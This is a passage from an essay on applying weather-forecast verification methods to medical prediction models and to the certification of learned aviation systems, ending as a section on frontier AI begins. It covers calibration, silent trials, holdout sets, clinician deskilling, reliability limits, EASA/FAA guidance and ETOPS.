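| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 35 |

MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The alert levels also show that the same score meant different things in different hospitals. A hospital therefore needs to test a system on its own patients, much as a weather service in a country with few stations can't rely on a model's average performance worldwide.

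The ground truth still depended partly on doctors, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert that prompted those orders could help make its own prediction come true. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

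### Calibration

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a model doubled every patient's predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same, but doctors would treat many more people. *Calibration* (2019) gives an example from a study of two million British patients. Two models predicted the risk of heart disease and stroke within ten years, with almost identical AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, the first would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second would select 206. The second model overestimated risk, even though its AUC was slightly higher.

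Checking calibration is one of the easiest weather practices to copy, but reviews have found that researchers check it far less often than AUC when they evaluate medical models. The check compares stated risks with observed frequencies, and *Calibration* cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients who had the event and 200 who didn't for a reasonably precise result. At the rates in the 2021 study, Michigan would see 200 sepsis cases in less than a month. A small hospital might need years, and would do better to pool its data with similar hospitals.

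The calibration of medical software needs rechecking because patients, referrals and treatments change. Weather forecasters became well calibrated under regular scoring, while physicians in the pneumonia study, who lacked similar feedback, greatly overestimated risk. A hospital also lacks that feedback if it never compares its software's predictions with outcomes.

### Silent trials

A silent trial is the medical equivalent of a parallel run. The model makes predictions about current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output. The trial can reveal the same kinds of faults as a parallel run of a weather model.

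*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on held-back images from the original dataset, but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger and more of them had problems with the right kidney, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the developers had trained the model on JPEG files, while the trial used PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85.

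The team had used those patients to find the fault, so they needed new ones to check the repair. After retraining, the model reached an AUC of about 0.91 in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys. The team could not have found the problem using the original dataset, because all its images had the same format.

The quality of silent trials varies widely. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found no formal guidelines for them. Some trials used measures with little clinical relevance, and others reported almost nothing about how the model performed in the clinic. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched more broadly for evidence on medical AI after development and found only 18 eligible studies. They included only peer-reviewed work in English and excluded regulators' databases,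 so hospitals have probably done more testing than this suggests, but unpublished tests are of little use to other hospitals choosing the same software.

Even a perfect silent trial can't show whether acting on the predictions helps patients, because doctors don't see the predictions during the trial. Suppose a model correctly identifies 50 patients who will deteriorate. If doctors have already recognised 45 of them and have no effective treatment for the other five, showing them the predictions won't help these patients. Doctors might also ignore the alerts, or order risky tests because of false ones.

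In a silent trial, nobody acts on the model's predictions, so the outcomes reflect existing care and the hospital can score the model much as a weather service scores its forecasts. To learn whether the model helps, the hospital then needs to compare patients whose clinicians use it with similar patients whose clinicians don't.

### How long the outcome can take

The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) compared AI-supported screening with Sweden's standard practice, in which two radiologists normally read each breast X-ray. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of the two methods. In the AI-supported group, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read the images and marked suspicious areas for them.

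In early results, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. But finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some would never have made the woman ill. The researchers also needed to know about interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive and which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening.

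This meant following each woman for two years. Enrolment began in April 2021, and follow-up finished by December 2025. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (82 cases against 93), a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

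Before seeing the results, the MASAI researchers had decided to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in missed cancers, which they narrowly did. Lund University announced fewer missed cancers in its headline. That is true of the women in the trial, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be luck. If the true rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MASAI is good evidence that radiologists can do much less reading without missing many more cancers, but it doesn't establish that they will miss fewer.

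MASAI took almost five years to report its main result, and by then hospitals could probably buy newer software than the version it tested. Interval cancers are also only a substitute for the outcome that matters most, deaths from breast cancer, which would take even longer to measure.

### When a correct model looks wrong

After launch, doctors see the predictions and act on them, so scoring gets harder. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and correctly gives each a 50% risk of a serious event, such as a heart attack, if nobody treats them. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents 60% of the events. The number the hospital sees is

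$$100 \times 0.5 \times (1 - 0.6) = 20$$

The model was right to predict 50 events, but doctors prevented 30 of them. Because only 20 happened, an ordinary calibration check would wrongly show that the model greatly overestimates risk.

Recalibrating the model to correct this would be dangerous. If the hospital lowered the predicted risk for such patients to 20%, and doctors treated only patients above 30%, the next 100 would go untreated and about 50 would have the event. Another recalibration would then raise the predicted risk to 50% again. Doctors would resume treatment, fewer patients would have the event, and the model would again appear to overestimate risk, so the cycle could repeat.

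The 20 events can't settle the matter by themselves, because very different situations would produce the same number:

| Risk without treatment | Events that treatment prevents | Events seen | Events if treatment stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 60% | 20 | 50 |
| 80% | 75% | 20 | 80 |

A prediction that changes the outcome it predicts can also make a harmful model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with late-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the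 patients it would help most.

Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with treatment and 20% without it. Once the hospital uses the model, it stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, and their survival falls from 40% to 20%. The two groups now differ more, so the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, and a hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the launch had gone well.

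Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatment, its use has not changed the outcomes it predicts. At best, it may have spared some patients a treatment that wasn't helping. A weather service wants its model to stay calibrated after launch, but if a model meant to prevent heart attacks stays calibrated, its use has not reduced them.

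### Estimating what would have happened

To check such a model, a hospital has to estimate what would have happened without it. The most reliable way is to show doctors the predictions for only some patients, chosen at random. The two groups of patients are then alike on average, so a difference in outcomes shows the effect of using the model. Randomising whole wards or hospitals can be easier, but it requires more patients for the same precision.

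A hospital can also use a causal estimate of a treatment's effect to work out how many events would have occurred without it. If earlier trials showed that the treatment prevents 60% of events, 20 events among treated patients imply $20/(1-0.6) = 50$ without treatment. If the treatment really prevents only 40%, the number is about 33. Doctors often choose whom to treat for reasons that the records don't contain, so the untreated patients may have been healthier to begin with. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) shows that the risk must refer to a stated treatment plan, because a model that predicts risk without one particular drug needs a different test from one that predicts risk if doctors do nothing.

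A third option is to hold out a group of patients whose doctors never receive the scores. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. The hospital retrains the model only on the held-out patients, whose outcomes the scores have not affected. If the group is too small, the updated model will be inaccurate, and if it is too large, too many patients go without a useful prediction.

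Withholding the score can harm many patients. If the hospital withheld it for 100 of the patients in the example, and doctors treated none of them, the hospital would learn their risk to within about 10 percentage points, but about 30 of them would have an event that treatment could have prevented. In reality, doctors would recognise and treat some of these patients anyway. This would reduce the harm, but the hospital would then be measuring the risk under ordinary care rather than the risk without treatment.

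*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines whether it is acceptable to withhold a model's risk score from some patients so that their data can be used to update the model. A doctor who has a useful score should use it for their patient. But if every doctor does so, updates will gradually make the model underestimate risk, which harms later patients. Choosing the held-out group at random gives the best data, but those patients have not agreed to go without the score. Asking for volunteers respects their choice, but volunteers are seldom typical of all patients. Holding out whole hospitals treats neighbours alike, but makes care depend on where people live. If going without the score could seriously harm someone, Chislett and colleagues think that even consent may not justify withholding it.

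Withholding a model from some patients raises the least ethical concern before launch, when nobody knows whether it helps and those patients may lose nothing. Hospitals should therefore randomise when they introduce a model. Once staff depend on it, as they did on Epic's alerts, even hiding its output for a silent test may be impractical.

### Do clinicians lose their skill?

Hospitals usually rely on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes. Leonard Snellman worried that forecasters who normally accepted automated guidance would be unable to take over when it failed. A 2025 colonoscopy study raised the same concern about doctors.

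Four Polish centres began using AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after. In The Hospitalist, two of the researchers said the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

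The study was observational, and other explanations are possible. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months. Zhou notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that it is unclear how patients came to be examined without AI after its introduction.

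Differences in the patients' sex and age don't explain the drop, however. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen slightly. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for both factors.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI. Afterwards it was 36.3%, but the three doctors with the lowest rates before AI did few examinations in that last phase. Adjusting for differences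 between the doctors removed nearly all of the lasting gain.

The results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one, but a smaller loss remains possible. The two studies also tested doctors under different conditions. In Poland, AI was available for some examinations and not others, so doctors may have paid less attention when it was off without having lost any ability. In Norway, the doctors had stopped using AI altogether.

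Loss of skill would also distort trials of AI. In a review of 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. If regular use of AI had made some of the doctors worse without it, part of that gap would come from poorer unaided examinations. Hospitals could look for loss of skill by asking clinicians to record their judgment before they see the model's, at least for a random sample of cases, and checking both against the outcome.

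### Approving changes and monitoring devices

Weather services revise their models often. In the US, an important change to a medical device has usually required a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which discourages developers from fixing faults. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The developer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the developer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in 2024.

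The procedure for updating a medical device resembles ECMWF's upgrade procedure, except that the device maker has to commit to its tests and pass marks beforehand, while ECMWF weighs hundreds of scores after seeing them. The device maker therefore has less room to find a reason for accepting a disappointing update.

The FDA has been less definite about monitoring, which it has encouraged without requiring every developer to measure and publish a device's accuracy after launch. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. This rule works better for a broken pump than for a model that slowly loses accuracy, because each wrong prediction may look like an ordinary error. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers plan how to monitor AI devices in use. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the devices' performance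 and detect deterioration, but the request created no new duties.

The European Union's rules are stricter on this point. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life. For all but the lowest-risk devices, they must also write regular safety reports. The EU's 2024 AI Act will add monitoring duties for high-risk systems, including many medical devices, and allows developers of systems that keep learning to have changes assessed in advance. The Act set August 2027 as the start date for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to a year.

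Neither set of rules solves the problem of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. A developer could follow an approved plan exactly and still recalibrate a model's prediction from 50% to 20% because treatment had prevented many of the predicted events. If a plan allows recalibration, the regulator should therefore ask the developer to state in it whose outcomes will be used and how it will account for treatment.

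### Is the comparison misleading?

In *Precision Medicine & Precision Weather* (2015), the physiologist Michael Joyner rejected the analogy between medicine and weather forecasting. He was answering enthusiasts who thought that enough data would let doctors forecast each person's diseases. He argued that weather services have continuous, accurate measurements from most of the world and a century of records, and that even the most closely monitored patient provides nothing comparable.

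Joyner also argued that doctors are trying to predict something harder. A weather forecast gives the temperature outside, but a doctor wants the equivalent of the temperature in one room of a particular house, which depends on the insulation, the thermostat and whether someone has opened a window. Many diseases are failures of the body's control systems, and people change their behaviour in response to their surroundings. He does not think more detailed knowledge of genes and cells would solve this problem, because the same building blocks can produce very different structures.

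Joyner is probably right that collecting more data won't by itself make medical predictions as accurate as weather forecasts, but hospitals can still use the weather services' methods. Skill is measured against a baseline, so a hospital can test whether a model improves on current care even if disease is hard to predict. If Joyner is right and many medical models are poor, hospitals have more reason to test them. The Michigan researchers didn't need to know why sepsis is hard to predict to find that Epic's model missed two thirds of cases.

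In *The application of weather forecasting techniques to health forecasting*, Clare Bryden, who worked on health forecasting at the Met Office from 2005 to 2007, suggests testing health forecasts on past data and comparing them with long-term averages or the same time last year. For weather forecasts, Bryden wants an outside agency to choose the main measure of skill, so that forecasters can't pick the one that makes them look best. Hospitals could apply the same rule to software suppliers. But Bryden also notes that the weather doesn't change in response to a forecast. This is a more serious obstacle than poor data, because better sensors would not show a hospital what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

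The Met Office closed its health forecasting project years ago. Bryden says the project closed because it was hard to build a service while the structure and staff of Britain's National Health Service kept changing.

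## What can aviation take from weather practice?

A large hospital can see enough sepsis cases in a month to check whether a model's stated risks are right, but the most serious failures in aviation hardly ever happen. No practical amount of flying could show that an airliner's most critical systems are safe enough, so regulators approve these systems mainly on the basis of how engineers designed and checked them.

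### One failure in a billion flight hours

US and European rules for large airliners require any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable". By convention, this means less than one in a billion per flight hour. The number comes from an old accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that a new airliner might have 100 different ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and they divided the allowance equally among them:

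$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it gets through $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

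To bring the limit down to one failure per billion hours, the system needs 3 billion failure-free hours. If 10,000 aircraft carried it and flew continuously, this would take 34 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Less serious failures have easier targets. The table applies the same formula to them. The letters are the levels of rigour that regulators expect when engineers develop software that could cause each kind of failure.

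| Effect of failure | Level | Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | 10,000 aircraft always flying | 10 aircraft always flying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 34 years | 34,000 years |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 4 months | 340 years |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 hours | 3.4 years |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 18 minutes | 12 days |

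A manufacturer seeking approval has only a few test aircraft, so the last column is more realistic. Test flights alone could show that a level D system meets its target, and perhaps a level C system if testing continued for a very long time. A large fleet could provide the evidence for level B within a few years, but only while carrying passengers.

### Can clever testing get round the limit?

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined possible shortcuts for measuring reliability. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, engineers testing 10,000 copies of the system at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

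Engineers normally fix bugs as they find them, so they could plot the failure rate after each fix and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other programs, finding the last bug needed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

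Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, at least two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. The actual rate is likely to be higher because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and far more of their failures coincided than independence would predict.

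Testing can't easily establish independence either. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 100 million per hour, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a program receives only one input a day, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the target in about 16 months. The exception doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. The 16-month estimate also assumes that the engineers can tell whether each answer is right.

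Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how confident someone should be after a long run without failures. If that person starts out treating all failure rates as equally plausible, the chance of getting through another $m$ hours after $n$ failure-free ones is

$$\int_0^\infty n e^{-n\lambda}\, e^{-m\lambda}\, d\lambda = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

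After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. Someone already confident in the system would get a higher figure, but most of that confidence would come from their starting belief, not from the test. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

Even a long record applies only to the conditions that produced it. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. On its first flight, in 1996, Ariane 5's higher horizontal speed produced a number too large for one part of the program to store, and the rocket broke up within a minute of launch. The backup unit could not take over because it ran the same software and had just failed in the same way.

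### Design assurance

Because nobody can measure such low failure rates directly, aviation relies on design assurance, meaning confidence drawn from how a system was specified, built and checked. Engineers first work out what would happen if each function failed, which determines its level from A to D, or E if the failure would have no effect on safety. They then write down what the software has to do and break this into more detailed requirements. Every requirement needs a test, and every piece of code has to trace back to a requirement, which exposes behaviour that nobody asked for. The main software standard, DO-178C, sets 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A, where someone independent must check many of the results.

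For hardware, manufacturers also use redundancy, such as several computers with separate power supplies. Electrically isolated computers don't usually wear out at the same moment, so Butler and Finelli thought it reasonable to assume that their physical failures are independent, but not failures caused by design mistakes.

Design assurance doesn't produce a failure rate, and it is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had classed an unintended activation as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly counteract it. That assumption proved wrong in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. ECMWF could find a rain and snow fault in AIFS after launch and correct it six months later, but an airline can't learn about critical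 faults this way.

The best evidence for design assurance is indirect. Airliners have carried software developed under it for decades, and few accidents have resulted from coding errors. This record suggests that the process works as a whole, but it doesn't show how much each of the 71 objectives contributes, so it is hard to know which ones a learned system could safely omit.

### Why learned systems fit it badly

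A learned system's detailed behaviour comes from its training data, so engineers can't trace it back to written requirements. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that the numbers inside a neural network have no meaning a person can read, so nobody can point to the part that implements a particular requirement.

Ordinary test coverage also stops being useful for neural networks. In a conventional program, it shows when no test has run the instructions for handling a failed sensor. In a network, every input passes through all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. According to 2023 slides from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, such coverage also can't reveal unintended behaviour or missing training data.

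The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to add "learning assurance". They have to define the system's operating conditions and show that the data represent them. They test the network on separate data and estimate how much worse it could do on new cases. They also have to show that it performs no worse when they move it from the powerful computers used in training to the smaller ones on an aircraft. Kwong and colleagues' kidney model failed because the image format changed, which shows why this last check matters.

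The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, is concerned that this puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wants evidence about the network's expected error, the confidence of its outputs and how much those outputs change when the input changes slightly. This is much closer to how weather services verify a model, and it would catch a network that performs badly despite a careful development process. But the $3/n$ limit still applies. If a network makes no dangerous errors on 100,000 independent test images, its true error rate could still be 3 in 100,000, even if the images perfectly represent what the aircraft will see.

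In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues try a different approach, using an example system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. The developer has to argue that the system's stated purpose is the right one, that the system achieves it, and that anything else it does is harmless. Because these properties are broad, developers have more freedom in choosing their evidence. The third is probably the hardest to establish for a network, since nobody has a complete list of its other behaviors.

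### Where the rules stand

EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020, and the FAA followed four years later (AIN, *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, 2024). The FAA admitted that the industry still had no method for assuring the safety of AI (Unmanned Airspace, *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*). It plans to start with less critical uses and work out the evidence case by case, while EASA is writing general rules first.

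EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems work with little or no human involvement. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first AI rules, which cover Levels 1 and 2 and are partly a response to the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released draft guidance that extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026).

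The proposed rules would not allow a system to keep learning while in use. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that developers would have to retrain systems offline and introduce updates through a controlled process. Developers would also have to monitor each system in service with measurable indicators. This monitoring is more informative when the model is frozen, because all the recorded hours then apply to the same network.

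Both regulators are helping to write a joint standard, which the US-based body SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European partner, EUROCAE, calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between August and mid-September 2025. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

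The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA also plans to exclude learned components at A and B at first. These are the levels that a manufacturer could not test by flying before approval. At C and D, a record of flights could at least partly make up for weaknesses in design assurance. At A and B, a developer would have no convincing evidence from either flights or design assurance.

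Approvals have progressed less than the amount of guidance might suggest. Collins Aerospace and the FAA have agreed on how Collins could show that a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots meets the rules. The function is classified as level D, and the network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this work a valuable pathfinder, although one of them, Cofer, works for Collins. The agreement settles what evidence the FAA will accept, but it does not approve a finished product for use on aircraft.

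In Europe, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said in October 2024 that a first Level 1 system could be certified in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected formal approvals by the end of 2025. But a paper that EASA presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026 describes such uses as being explored and names no approved system.

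The AIA, which represents US aerospace manufacturers, wants experience with less critical systems to guide the rules for more critical ones. That experience could show which documents and tests are useful, but not that a network is safe enough for level A, because the target there is a million times stricter than at level D.

### What a proof about ACAS Xu covers

Mathematical proof might provide evidence that flying can't. Researchers have tried this most often on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original system looks up its advice in tables of more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the tables in a few megabytes. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

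Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked these networks with a program called Reluplex. Each unit in the networks passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the network is a linear formula, which a computer can check over a whole range of inputs at once. Each network has 300 of these units, and so up to $2^{300}$ combinations, but Reluplex can rule out large groups of them together.

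Reluplex proved that many of the networks always recommend a turn when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated distances and speeds. A proof like this covers every input in the range, which no amount of test flying could do. For some other properties, Reluplex either found inputs that violated them or ran out of time.

The proof covers only the property that the researchers wrote down. A recommendation to turn does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because that depends on a whole series of recommendations and on how both aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, checked complete encounters and found some that ended in a collision, even though they assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly and another aircraft that flies in a straight line.

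The result concerns early prototype networks, and the standardised version of ACAS Xu uses the lookup tables instead. Real sensors and pilots would add further problems, and so would rounding errors if the aircraft's computer calculates less exactly than the proof assumes.

ACAS Xu is also unusually easy to check formally, because its inputs have clear physical meanings and the tables give the intended answer for any situation engineers want to test. A network that detects runways in camera images has no such table, and nobody has a mathematical definition of every image that contains a runway. Formal checking is therefore most useful for small networks that replace a known calculation, where it can rule out particular mistakes.

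### Engines that earned longer routes

Aviation regulators have already used engines' measured record to set rules. From 1953, US rules required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes' flight of a suitable airport, calculated at their speed on one engine. Jet engines proved far more reliable than piston engines. In 1985 the FAA began to allow 120 minutes for aircraft and airlines with a good enough record, and in 1988 it allowed 180. Flights beyond the 60-minute limit are known as extended twin-engine operations (ETOPS).

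The FAA counts how often engines shut down in flight. The usual route to approval requires at least 250,000 hours of experience across all engines of the type, and the limits get stricter as the permitted distance grows:

| Permitted flying time to an airport | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours | Shutdowns allowed in 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
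| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 |

Engine shutdowns are common enough to count, and the aircraft nearly always lands safely on the other engine. The minimum experience of 250,000 hours still leaves a lot of uncertainty. With five shutdowns in that time, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.047 per 1,000 hours, so it is useful that the count continues after approval.

The shutdown rate $r$ also gives an estimate of the much rarer event that regulators fear, the loss of both engines. Either engine may fail first, and the other then has to last up to three hours:

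$$2r \times 3r = 6r^2 = 6 \times (2 \times 10^{-5})^2 = 2.4 \times 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

This calculation is for an aircraft that is always three hours from an airport, so the average risk over a real flight would be lower. Engineers can use it to estimate a risk of a few in a billion from only a few hundred thousand hours of data. But it assumes that the engines fail independently, the same assumption that Butler and Finelli criticised for software.

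Both engines on an aircraft can fail from the same cause. In 2001 an Air Transat A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic because a leak that began at one drained the fuel for both. The crew glided to the Azores, and everyone survived. ETOPS rules are meant to reduce such shared causes, for example by restricting the same mechanic from doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit.

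Regulators can also reduce the permission. In 2018 the FAA cut the limit for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140 because blades in their engines were cracking. The FAA was concerned that if one engine stopped, hours at high power could make the other fail too.

Aviation regulators haven't always required a service record before approval. In 1995 the FAA approved the Boeing 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport before it had carried any passengers. The FAA relied on an unusually thorough test programme and on lessons from earlier twin-engine jets, which had shown which failures mattered. That history made early approval easier to justify, and learned systems don't yet have a similar one in aviation.

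### Which functions suit weather-style evidence?

Past performance is good evidence for a function that gives advice, runs often, leaves time to recover from mistakes and has outcomes the aircraft records. Recommending a cruising altitude meets all four conditions. A poor recommendation wastes some fuel, and the pilot can ignore it. An airline could run the network on thousands of flights without showing pilots its answers, and compare them with those of the original algorithm. It could then show the advice on randomly chosen flights and measure the fuel saved. Such a trial would avoid most of the ethical problems of withholding a medical model from patients.

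Predicting when parts will fail is also a good candidate, provided that airlines keep their normal inspections. If mechanics replace a part because of a prediction, it can't fail in flight, so the prediction changes the outcome, as in a hospital. But an airline can send the part to a workshop to see how worn it was, which often gives better evidence of whether the prediction was right than a doctor could get from a treated patient.

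A network that finds the runway with a camera is a harder case. It could run silently while pilots land using existing instruments, and compare its estimate of the aircraft's position with the instruments' estimate. Weeks of landings might reveal trouble with snow or low sun. But as with the strongest hurricanes, there are too few of the cases that matter most. Even if every one of the roughly 40 million airline flights a year tested the network, it would take 75 years without a dangerous error to show that such errors happen less than once in a billion landings.

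Regulators could make better use of those landings by following the example of ETOPS. Airlines could count smaller, recoverable errors, while a separate instrument caught the large ones. Regulators could then allow the network to land in worse visibility as its record grew, and tighten the limits if that record deteriorated. The manufacturer would still need design assurance for the separate instrument, and good reasons to think that the instrument and the network wouldn't fail together. EASA already accepts a similar principle for AI tools on the ground, which may not need qualification if something else fully and independently checks their output.

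A pilot is a weaker safeguard than a separate instrument when there are only seconds to react, as the 737 MAX crashes showed. Pilots may also become less practised at taking over, which was Snellman's worry about forecasters. EASA also warns in its paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

Flight controls and collision avoidance are poor candidates for approval based on their track record. Flight controls act many times a second and may leave no time to recover from a mistake. Dangerous encounters between aircraft are rare, and a system that tells one aircraft to turn changes what happens next. Airlines should still record how these systems perform, which can expose wrong assumptions, but a clean record can't justify approving them. For now, regulators have good reason to keep learned systems out of functions at levels A and B unless a conventional system can independently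 prevent their mistakes from causing an accident.

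## What can frontier AI developers and regulators take from weather practice?

Aviation regulators rely on design assurance because they can't count the failures they fear most. Frontier AI developers have the same difficulty with only some of their claims about a model. One model may write software, predict elections and plan experiments, so there is no single outcome, like tomorrow's temperature, to score it against. Anyone borrowing from the weather services therefore has to take each claim separately and ask what would show it was wrong.

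### What would the outcome be?

| Claim about a model | Outcome to check | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Its code works | Whether the program passes its tests | Seconds, almost free |
| It gives good probabilities for future events | Whether the events happen | Days to months, cheap |
| It does research as well as an employee | An expert's judgement of the work | Skilled labour for every task |
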